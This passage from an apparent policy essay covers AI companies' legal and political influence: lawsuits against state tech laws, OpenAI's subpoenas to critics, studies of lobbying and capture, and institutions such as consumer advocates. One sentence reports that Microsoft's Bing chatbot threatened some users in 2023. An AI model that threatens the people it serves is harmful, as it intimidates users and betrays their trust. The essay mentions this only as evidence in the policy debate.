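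A running total would also be misleading because rulings get reversed. The Ohio case would have counted as a NetChoice victory from April 2025, when a trial judge permanently blocked the state's law, until the appeals court's decision 14 months later. In *Constitutional Barriers to Social Media Regulation* (2025), published by the trade group CCIA, Wham called the Arkansas decision a landmark that had reshaped lawmakers' ability to regulate social media. Within eight months, higher courts had allowed laws in Mississippi and Florida to operate.

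The longest-running cases concern laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021 to stop large platforms from removing certain political content. NetChoice and CCIA sued, and CCIA says the two groups stopped the laws from taking effect. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts. It said platforms can be engaging in protected expression when they choose and arrange posts, but that nobody had properly examined everything the laws covered.

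The problem was that NetChoice had brought a "facial" challenge, which asks a court to strike down a whole law instead of one application of it. After *Moody*, the challenger has to show what the law does to each kind of service it covers, such as a news feed, private messages or a payment app, and that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. That takes more evidence and more lawyers, which makes NetChoice's cases harder to win and would be an even greater obstacle for a small group bringing the same challenge.

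Judge Robert Hinkle, who first ruled against the Florida law in 2021, refused in June 2026 to decide the case for either side without a trial, according to Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026). Suspending a law early in a case can therefore free companies from it for years, even if the state eventually wins.

### How states have rewritten their laws

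In 2023, Utah passed a law requiring parental consent for a minor to open a social media account. NetChoice sued that December, and the legislature replaced the law in March 2024, before any judge had ruled on it. The new law no longer required consent to open an account but still required age checks and restricted features such as autoplay. NetChoice challenged that law too, and a judge suspended it in September 2024.

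The timing suggests that NetChoice's suit influenced Utah's first rewrite of its law, although legislators may also have had second thoughts. NetChoice obtained a weaker law without a judgment, so a count of court wins would not include this result. It then objected to the weaker law too, so the rewrite did not end the dispute. Arkansas also passed new social media laws after losing in court in March 2025, and NetChoice went back to court that year.

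Other states have turned to warning labels, which leave minors free to use a service. These raise a different constitutional problem, because a warning is speech that the company did not choose. Courts usually accept a requirement to state plain facts about a product, such as the ingredients in food. They are more sceptical when the message is disputed, as the effect of social media on mental health is.

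Rewriting a law can also affect who pays the lawyers. A plaintiff who wins a constitutional case against a state can usually recover its legal fees. But in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wins only a temporary suspension of a law cannot recover those fees if the state then repeals the law and ends the case. A trade association can bear that expense more easily than a small civil-rights group.

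### Lawsuits as a protection for speech

There is a good argument that suits like NetChoice's protect people who are unlikely to sue on their own. A legislature may pass a popular law that violates the Constitution, particularly if its supporters say it protects children. A 15-year-old who loses access to a support forum probably won't sue, and an adult who dislikes showing identification will probably just close the page. A trade association has the money and the motive to challenge the law in court. Civil-liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, have filed briefs on NetChoice's side.

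In *NetChoice Sues California Once Again* (2024), Mike Masnick of Techdirt called California's law on addictive feeds "obviously unconstitutional". Ten months later, the appeals court left most of it in force. The ruling shows that laws critics consider hopeless can survive, though it doesn't prove Masnick wrong about the policy.

An industry's interest in free speech also has limits. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Techdirt reports that most of the internet industry stayed out of the case because companies did not want to defend such sites. Masnick thinks this was a mistake, and he sees the Ohio ruling a year later as part of the spread of age checks to other websites. The episode exposes a weakness in Galanter's theory, because a repeat player can choose its own cases but cannot stop others from bringing cases that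 set precedents it dislikes.

The companies' defeats are evidence that money does not decide these cases. TikTok could afford excellent lawyers, but in January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law requiring its Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. TikTok kept operating after the ruling because President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement.

### AI companies against state AI laws

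Elon Musk's xAI has challenged state AI laws more actively than any other AI developer. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The company argued that its choice of data was a trade secret, so forced disclosure would take its property without compensation. It also argued that the law compelled it to speak and was too vague.

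In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. He was not persuaded that xAI had identified particular trade secrets the law would force it to reveal. The ruling was preliminary, so xAI could still win with better evidence, but it had to comply in the meantime.

The California case is relevant to frontier safety laws because those laws also require companies to publish information, although the case does not challenge one. xAI's suits against Colorado and Minnesota, which the Justice Department backed, do not challenge frontier safety laws either.

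An earlier challenge was more successful. X, then a separate company also owned by Musk, sued over a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that requiring these reports probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. California settled in February 2025, agreed not to enforce those requirements, and paid about $345,000 towards X's legal fees.

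A developer could use that decision to challenge a duty to publish a safety plan, arguing that the state was forcing it to give an opinion on the disputed question of whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The state could answer that a plan describes what the company does, such as which tests it runs and who can stop a release. That answer seems stronger for incident reports sent privately to an agency, which are closer to the reports companies already file about accidents and pollution. A free-speech challenge to the hypothetical testing duty would probably be harder still, because that duty mainly regulates conduct.

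Large developers may also have reasons not to sue. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois audit law, and a developer that promises safety to its customers might not want to argue publicly for the right to keep its plans secret. A trade association can bring the case instead, which spares any one member the bad publicity.

### Agency rules after Chevron

Federal agencies lost an important advantage in court in 2024. Under Chevron deference, a doctrine named for a 1984 case, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if they preferred another reading. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended the doctrine and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

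Suppose Congress requires developers to test every "major update" to a model, and an agency decides that this includes any update that adds 10 per cent to the training computation. Under Chevron, a developer challenging that definition would have had to show that it was unreasonable. Now the developer only has to persuade the judge that another definition fits the statute better. It can hire computer scientists and former government lawyers to make that argument, and the agency's expertise counts only as far as the judge finds it persuasive.

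The change may be large. Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker found in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) that agencies won 77 per cent of disputes over the meaning of a statute when appeals judges applied Chevron, and 56 per cent when judges used a weaker standard, under which they consider the agency's view but need not accept it. In the earlier example of the threatened lawsuit, a 77 per cent chance of winning makes the strict rule worth 67, so the agency issues it. A 56 per cent chance makes it worth only 46, so the agency issues the mild rule instead. The real effect is probably smaller, because judges may have applied Chevron mostly in cases where the agency already had a good argument.

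The net neutrality rules were the first major technology regulation struck down after *Loper Bright*. The FCC restored them in 2024, broadband associations sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for the associations in January 2025. The judges said they no longer had to defer to the FCC, which had changed its reading of the same statute several times.

But the end of Chevron can also hurt companies. If the FCC tried to override state AI laws, states could argue that no statute gives it that power, and the judge would not have to defer to the FCC's view. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by writing that "major update" has the meaning the agency sets by rule. Judges still give agencies some latitude on questions of fact, such as how dangerous a capability is. State courts follow their own principles when they review state agencies, so *Loper Bright* does not directly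 weaken rules made under New York's RAISE Act.

Safety-oriented rules now depend more on the statute's wording. A legislator who leaves a term vague to win votes takes a greater risk that a court will read it narrowly, and lobbyists have more reason to fight over definitions before a bill passes.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

A company's legal capacity can also put pressure on its critics. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was trying to stop OpenAI from changing its nonprofit structure.

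One recipient was Encode, a small AI safety group that was sponsoring California's SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August with a subpoena for private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The subpoena also covered documents about SB 53. Calvin accused OpenAI of using Musk's lawsuit to intimidate its critics and denied that Musk had funded Encode. The head of another group, The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for information about the group's funding and contacts with journalists.

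OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief supporting Musk's side. He said several groups critical of OpenAI had appeared soon after Musk sued, and that the company wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were working with him. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

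Part of this explanation is reasonable. A defendant may investigate whether its opponent is secretly paying groups that appear independent. Companies have sometimes made such payments to charities that comment on agency rules. Questions about Musk's money serve that purpose, but a request for all of a group's communications about a state bill is much harder to connect to OpenAI's corporate structure. Even an OpenAI employee, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

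Answering a subpoena is a heavier burden for a small group than for a large company, even when the sender has a good reason for it. If a response costs $30,000 in lawyers' fees and staff time, that is 5 per cent of the annual budget of a group that spends $600,000, but a trivial sum for OpenAI. The group may also worry that donors or officials will stop writing to it if a company can read their messages.

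There is no sign that the subpoenas changed SB 53. Encode continued to support the bill, and Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, before Calvin described the subpoena in public. The dispute then brought OpenAI bad publicity and Encode much attention. If the subpoenas deterred anyone, it would be groups that saw what happened to Encode and decided not to criticise a company, and those groups have little reason to say so publicly.

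## What interviews and press reports show about AI companies' influence

Companies influence officials in some ways that leave no lobbying report, public comment or court file. A legislator may pick up a company's view of a problem over dinner, and an official may go easy on a firm where she hopes to work. Researchers study these informal channels by interviewing people who have seen them or by collecting press reports.

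### Seventeen interviews in early 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) about how companies were trying to influence US policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, and five were with academics and other researchers. Six were with people at US think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation, and four were with people at European and British think tanks. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

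The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked what was missing and which channels mattered most at the time. Two of the researchers then drew up categories for the answers, and the other two independently sorted the transcripts into them. The team settled disagreements by discussion and says there were few, but gives no figure.

| Channel | What it covers | Interviews |
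|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic influence | Research funding and other ties to universities | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
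| Media influence | Sponsored content, joint events and ties to journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

These numbers count the interviews that identified a channel as important and don't measure how much it changed any policy. One more interview could have tied information management with academic influence.

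The ranking also dates from early 2024, when no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Experts mentioned donations in only four interviews, although Andreessen Horowitz had recently announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology. One expert said many elected officials had read the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. More experts would probably mention money if they were interviewed after the super PAC spending of 2026.

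Most interviewees did not think US AI policy was already captured. Interviewees also disagreed about what the policy should achieve. They named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview. Without an agreed goal, it is hard to tell when a policy has moved away from the public interest.

### What happens outside the records

The interviews are most useful for their descriptions of lobbying. A think tank executive told Wei and colleagues about dinners where hosts "stretched" the limits on gifts "to their broadest definition". A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce more easily. Groups that care about a rule but employ no engineers then drop out of the discussion, which a count of meetings would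 not show.

Several interviewees discussed jobs as a possible source of influence. One recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to work on policy for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. The aide may have secured the second seat, or Microsoft may have received it because it was one of the largest companies in the field. Technology companies have also helped pay for technical staff in Congress. A former staffer thought that such expertise made offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. The experts may have been protecting their funders, or they may have noticed when a proposal wouldn't work.

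The same person said that companies often support university researchers who already agree with them instead of paying others to change their minds. This resembles the legislative subsidy model, with professors in place of legislators. A researcher can be sincere and still have a large audience because of a company's money. Academics also need computing power that few universities can afford, so they may choose questions that interest the companies able to supply it.

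However, the experts may have shared an outlook. The researchers looked for people with different politics, but found some through their own contacts and asked only about influence that could harm the public. A company lobbyist might have described the same dinner as a chance to explain why a clause would fail. Interviewees can also repeat the same rumour or news story, in which case their agreement adds no evidence. Two experts independently brought up the former French minister who lobbied for Mistral, a case that newspapers had already covered.

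### A hundred news articles

News reports can be checked by anyone, which anonymous interviews cannot. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms of capture" and looked for them in 100 articles. The mechanisms fall into five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and private meetings;
- conflicting involvement, such as officials who own shares in a company they regulate;
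- market influence, such as a dominant firm setting a technical standard;
- "elusion of law", which includes ignoring laws, reading them in a self-serving way and retaliating against whistleblowers;
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or playing down risks.

The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 they had shared with one another in a private forum. They found the other 75 by searching Google News for periods around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The search produced 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles whose titles contained certain words, such as "regulat-", "antitrust" or the name of a large technology company, then removed irrelevant ones and sampled from the remaining 181.

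Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every difference and dropped any label they could not agree on. The final count was 249 instances. The most common categories were influence on knowledge and debate, and elusion of law.

| | Researchers' own pool (25 articles) | Reuters (75 articles) |
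|---|---|---|
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention moves between government and industry | 24% | 5% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| "Red tape" | 28% | 11% |
| "Competitiveness" | 24% | 8% |

The last three rows list arguments against regulation that appeared in the articles. "Regulation stifles innovation" was the most common overall, in 16 per cent of articles, followed by "red tape" in 15 per cent. Appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about losing an AI race, came third.

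The gap between the columns shows how much the results depend on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying was 13 times as common in the articles they had collected themselves as in those from Reuters. Reuters reporters can easily cover a lawsuit or a summit speech, but they rarely see a private meeting, so the 3 per cent figure is a poor measure of how often companies lobby. Searching titles for "antitrust" may also partly explain why alleged breaches of the law were so common. A summary by Birhane and colleagues describes all 100 articles as published around the four events, but only the 75 from Reuters were selected that way.

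Some of the labels assume a bad motive. A company's complaint that a rule is unfair can count as "playing victim", and a minister's agreement with the company can count as "government adopting industry framing", whether or not the complaint is true. European companies had grounds for saying they could not meet the AI Act's deadlines without finished standards, because the standards were late.

Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure the extent of capture and that their results cannot show whether any mechanism affected a regulation. Yet they conclude that their findings reveal the "breadth and depth" of capture and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Their list of mechanisms is useful for deciding what to investigate, but counting those mechanisms in news articles does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

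### Fears that companies will weaken the rules

Both studies suggest that companies mostly want less regulation. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. One said AI developers did not yet have enough of a business to defend, which is no longer true of the largest ones. The other said legal barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, because the cost already keeps most competitors out.

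The case histories are stronger evidence for this view because they include a company's written request and the changes that followed. But a company may be right to ask for a weaker rule. One interviewee also thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect public safety.

Developers can also weaken regulation less obviously, by shifting it to other firms. Interviewees said that developers had pressed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models, which would place the duties on, for example, a hospital or bank that builds a product on a model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this choice with a mathematical model in which a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, a developer builds a general-purpose system, and a specialist firm adapts it. They find that a weak standard for the specialist alone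 can backfire. This could happen if the developer does less safety work because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both can produce a safer and better product than no regulation, because each firm can rely on the other to do its share.

This theoretical result means that a law can protect people less than another with the same number of duties if it places those duties on the wrong company. It does not show that developers were trying to avoid work when they asked for rules on uses.

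### Rules that protect large developers

The opposite worry is that large companies will welcome safety rules because smaller ones cannot afford them. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Metcalf argues that AI safety is especially open to this kind of abuse. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the reasons include the subject's technical complexity and the small number of powerful firms. Metcalf notes that most people support regulating AI, and argues that this makes the design of the rules as important as their aims.

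The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, explains how this could happen even if safety groups are honest. It uses the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, named after two groups that benefited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited because the bans removed their legal competitors. In AI, safety advocates would supply the moral argument and large developers would profit. The institute accepts that many advocates are sincere, but argues that developers have a strong motive because competition is fierce. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023.

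A company's motive to seek rules that hold back rivals is not evidence that it did so. The best evidence is probably the May 2023 testimony to the US Senate by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who proposed a government licence for the most capable models. A licence could keep new companies out of the market, but Altman also said that the rules should not burden small companies, and OpenAI later opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. The state laws that did pass exempt start-ups from their main requirements, so they add little to the costs of a large developer's newest rivals.

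Ball (2025) also opposes a central AI regulator but rejects part of this argument. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep competitors out. He worries more about lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and others who could lose work to AI, because a single regulator would give them one place to lobby for limits on it. For example, they might ask for a rule requiring a licensed professional to review anything an AI system produces in their field. Such a rule could prevent some serious mistakes, but it would also protect the reviewers' incomes.

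Ball and the R Street Institute both prefer private oversight. Ball would let the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The R Street Institute expects private bodies to do careful work because they would lose business if nobody trusted them, and it cites credit-rating agencies as an example. Others cite the same agencies as a warning, because the banks that sold bonds before the 2008 financial crisis also paid for the ratings. Developers might likewise choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's safeguards against this depend on the government supervising the private bodies, so companies would still have an official to lobby.

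### Safety work as an argument against law

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that technical safety measures can steer governments towards voluntary standards. They find that developers describe their tests as scientific enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but say the science is still young when legislators propose binding rules. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 response to SB 1047 that the early state of the science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

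The two claims can both be true. A test may be good enough to warn a developer that something is wrong but not for a court to decide whether the developer broke the law. The argument can continue as long as the science keeps changing. Companies also pay for some of the research meant to settle it, for example through the AI Safety Fund, to which Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have contributed.

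Yew and Judge grant that the measures may protect people. Later events weaken their prediction that voluntary measures would replace law. Three state laws now require large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that several companies first adopted voluntarily. The voluntary frameworks gave legislators something to copy. They may also have limited what legislators asked for, because each company still writes its own framework.

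Other critics say that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms already happening, such as discrimination and surveillance. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi that tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. According to the post, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

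That is good evidence about public opinion. But while voters can care about several issues at once, a legislature can pass only so many bills in a session, and a sponsor may have to choose which issues to address. In Illinois, SB 315 left out the child-protection duties in its sponsor's earlier bill. This one case does not show that safety bills usually displace others, and the broader earlier bill might have failed.

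### Donors behind safety advocacy

Safety groups also have rich backers, whose funding is not limited to elections. In 2021 the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, tokens worth about $665 million on paper. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had funded a programme that paid the salaries of AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. It also reported that the foundation had given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a research organisation whose staff helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

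Foundations pay for staff, research and advice, the same methods that critics object to when companies use them. A foundation can also be wrong about what the public needs, and voters cannot remove it. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* adds that philanthropic interest in extinction risk ended up strengthening ties between governments and the industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by companies.

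The main reply is that donors to safety groups usually have no product to sell. Moskovitz is a less simple case because he invested early in Anthropic. But groups funded by these donors have campaigned for duties that most of the industry opposed, which would be odd if the donors were mainly serving AI companies. Support also depends on more than money. According to the forum post, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly.

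Donors fund research on both sides of the debate. RAND paid for the interview study by Wei and colleagues with gifts from supporters whom the study does not name. Birhane and colleagues disclose that the laboratory behind their study of news articles has grants from the MacArthur Foundation and from organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. This funding does not make either study wrong. For company-funded and foundation-funded studies alike, readers should ask whether the funder stood to gain from the result.

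There seems to be no reliable total for what donors spend on AI safety advocacy. Foundations publish many of their grants, but a single grant to a think tank may pay for technical research, publicity and meetings with officials. It is therefore impossible to say how far this money offsets the industry's larger number of lobbyists.

### Whether to wait for more evidence

Many disputes over safety rules are about how much evidence legislators should have before acting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demands for more evidence can become a way to delay. It gives the examples of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which supported research that cast doubt on the dangers of their products and then cited that doubt as a reason to wait.

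They also argue that the available evidence is lopsided because companies decide what to release. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers could not learn from the failure. A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart during launch in 1986.

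In 2024, seventeen researchers published an article arguing that "highly committal" AI policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues found that five of them, including a vice-president at Meta and several co-founders of AI start-ups, had company ties that the article did not list. The article was later updated to note that some authors had other affiliations, without naming them. The ties should have been disclosed, but they do not refute the argument, and by Casper and colleagues' count most of the authors had no such ties.

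There are good reasons to wait before regulating AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wants regulators to establish first what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems. His firm would benefit from a delay, but his request is reasonable. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, restricting it will prevent little harm.

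An early law can also regulate the wrong things. Ball points out that many legal thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. Because existing law is hard to change, such a mistake could last for years. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because researchers had strong evidence by the mid-1960s that smoking caused cancer, whereas the worst harms people fear from AI have not happened.

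How long a legislature should wait before requiring tests depends partly on whether waiting will produce any evidence. Suppose the tests would cost developers $20 million a year, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, in which case they would prevent $100 million of damage a year. The expected benefit is $10 million a year, which is less than the cost, so on these numbers the legislature should not require the tests yet.

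If a duty to report incidents and test results cost $1 million a year and soon showed whether the danger is real, the legislature could require the tests only if they were needed. That would have a 10 per cent chance of saving $80 million a year, which is worth $8 million a year on average, far more than the reporting duty would cost. Without the duty, legislators might be just as uncertain ten years later. Earlier action would be the better choice if the first clear evidence could be a catastrophe.

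Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of rule and set out 15 goals for policies that would help governments find and study risks. Many people who want more evidence could accept such rules without changing their minds about stricter ones. Newsom, for example, asked for evidence-based rules when he vetoed SB 1047, and later signed the reporting duties in SB 53. If a company asks for more evidence but opposes any duty to provide it, officials have good reason to suspect that it mainly wants a delay.

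## Institutions that offset unequal capacity

Requiring a company to report test results is of little use if nobody outside the company can judge them. Governments can reduce their dependence on well-resourced parties by paying for legislative staff, funding an office to argue for the public, making former officials wait before they lobby, or requiring lobbyists to disclose their work. US states have adopted these measures at different times and to different degrees, so researchers can compare states with and without them. The best evidence that any of these measures changed an official decision comes from electricity prices and municipal bonds. No published study appears to have made such a comparison for AI rules.

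### Legislative staff and model bills

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings companies together with state legislators, most of them Republicans, to write model bills that the legislators can introduce in their own states. Companies pay thousands of dollars a year to belong, and legislators pay $50. ALEC also answers research questions and supplies witnesses for hearings. Hall and Deardorff call this kind of help a subsidy, so it should matter most to sympathetic legislators who have little time and few staff.

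Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, tested this with an internal ALEC list of 231 state laws enacted in 1995 and based on its bills, and a survey of how legislators in 49 states spent their time. After accounting for ideology and ties to business, he estimated 14 ALEC laws for the state where legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy, and about two for the state where they spent the largest. In ten states with records of sponsors, junior legislators outside the leadership were also more likely to propose ALEC bills.

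One year of data cannot show that more staff would have reduced the number of ALEC laws. ALEC also compiled the list itself and boasted of its successes to the companies that funded it. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals with state bills and estimated that 1,573 laws enacted between 1995 and 2013 came from those proposals. That is about 83 a year, far below ALEC's count for 1995. ALEC may have exaggerated, 1995 may have been an unusual year, or the comparison may have missed some laws.

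*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Jansa, Hansen and Gray, 2018) measured how much states copied from one another by comparing the words in nearly 400 bills on 12 policies with those in earlier states' laws. A score of 100 means the same words in the same proportions. The predicted score was about 21 points lower in California, whose legislature has the most staff, pay and time, than in New Hampshire, whose legislature has the least. An extra $100,000 of staff spending per legislator was associated with a score about four points lower, while pay made no clear difference after accounting for staffing. But in an analysis better suited to the data, the staffing result could be due to chance.

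Copying can spread mistakes. Missouri's governor once vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model bill. Jansa also found that states that had copied more were about 12 per cent less successful in registering organ donors, according to Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022). States that copy may have weaker public services anyway, which could explain part of that gap.

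Copying another state's AI law can help industry or hurt it. New York lost the ban on releasing dangerous models when it adopted California's text, but a state that copied Illinois would gain an audit requirement. Good staff can help a legislator choose between such texts, but California and New York both weakened their AI bills despite having two of the best-resourced legislatures in the country. The bills' sponsors needed a governor's signature more than help with drafting. Extra staff would probably help most in small states, where a legislator may have nobody to explain a computing threshold. Even excellent staff, though, cannot check a company's claims about tests it has not published.

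### Publicly funded consumer advocates

In much of the United States, a state commission sets the prices that electric utilities may charge. A utility knows its own costs far better than the commission does, much as an AI developer knows its own models better than a regulator does. Between 1970 and 2003, 33 states created public offices to argue for consumers before these commissions. In 2009, a typical office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. These offices typically have a right to see the evidence a utility files, and they can bring their own expert witnesses and appeal to a court, but the commission makes the decision.

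*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) covers all 1,349 major price reviews of electric utilities from 1980 to 2007. Commissions in states with a consumer advocate allowed shareholders a return about 0.45 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 13.5 per cent. For the average utility, with $1.75 billion of shareholders' money invested, that comes to $7.9 million a year, several times the cost of a typical advocate's office. Utilities in these states were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a price review in a given year, perhaps because they expected less favourable decisions.

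An Illinois case shows how an advocate can have this effect. In 2006 the utility Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11 per cent. The Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower one. The commission allowed 10.045 per cent, slightly below the 10.19 per cent that its own staff had recommended.

States that create an advocate may be friendlier to consumers in other ways. To account for lasting differences between states, Fremeth and colleagues compared each state with itself over time. But only 16 states created their office after 1980, and seven of those did so in 1981, soon after the data began. They also used the presence of a state ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, to predict which states would have an advocate. This raised the estimate to 0.83 points. This check is not very convincing, because a state may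 appoint an ombudsman for the same political reasons that lead its commission to favour consumers.

Advocates can also serve one group at another's expense. Households appeared to save about $42 a year because businesses paid a larger share of the costs, and about $6 because profits were lower. The $42 estimate depends on three states, so it is much less certain than the $6 one. Governors appoint the head of the advocate's office in 15 states and attorneys general in seven, which gives politicians a way to influence whom it helps. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) found that Democratic governments were more likely to create advocates when they were unsure of re-election, apparently to protect their supporters from a later government. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* (Fremeth, Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2016) argues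 that firms respond to organised opposition by investing more in finding supporters of their own.

A public advocate's office with four engineers could read the companies' comments on the imagined testing duty in 30 working days, while the safety group's one engineer would need 120. But the consumer advocates' success probably owes much to their right to see the utility's evidence. Without a similar right, a public advocate on AI would be arguing about tests it had never seen. Commissions also have established methods for estimating a fair return, so an expert can make a good case for 10 per cent instead of 11. No comparable method exists for deciding how much testing makes a model safe enough to release.

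### Waiting periods before officials can lobby

Forty US states restrict what at least some officials can do after leaving office, usually by making them wait a year or two before lobbying. Clients pay well for a lobbyist's contacts, and waiting should make those contacts less valuable. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compares legislators in states that adopted such laws, before and after adoption, with legislators in states that adopted them later or never.

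| Outcome | Average | Change after a law |
|---|---|---|
| Former legislator registers as a lobbyist within one year | 6.1% | −3.9 points |
| Former legislator registers within two years | 9.4% | −5.4 points |
| Sitting legislator seeks re-election | 78% | +3.7 points |
| Candidate has no opponent | 31% | +9.4 points |
| Number of new candidates | 0.92 | −0.14 |

The laws therefore kept many legislators out of lobbying for a while, but they also made elections less competitive. Moderates and independents made up a smaller share of new candidates, perhaps because the prospect of lobbying later had been part of the appeal of office. The study does not measure whether these legislatures went on to pass different laws. A former legislator can also advise a company's lobbyists without registering as a lobbyist.

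*What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) examined official decisions using electricity prices from 1960 to 1996. Industrial customers' prices were roughly 5 to 9 per cent lower in the first four years after a state adopted revolving-door restrictions, but the effect then disappeared. Households' prices did not clearly change. Industrial prices in these states had already been about 3 to 4 per cent lower on the same measure in the five years before the laws, although that gap could be due to chance. The laws may therefore explain only about half of the later difference.

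*Search Frictions and Product Design in the Municipal Bond Market* (Brancaccio and Kang, 2022) provides some of the clearest evidence that a waiting period can affect the content of a public decision. When a city borrows by selling bonds, it usually negotiates the terms with a bank. Unusual terms make the bonds harder to trade, which can bring the bank more business because it knows who owns them. After states adopted waiting periods, local governments' bonds contained 6 per cent fewer unusual terms. Some of those terms, such as the right to repay early, are useful to a city, so a simpler bond is not always better.

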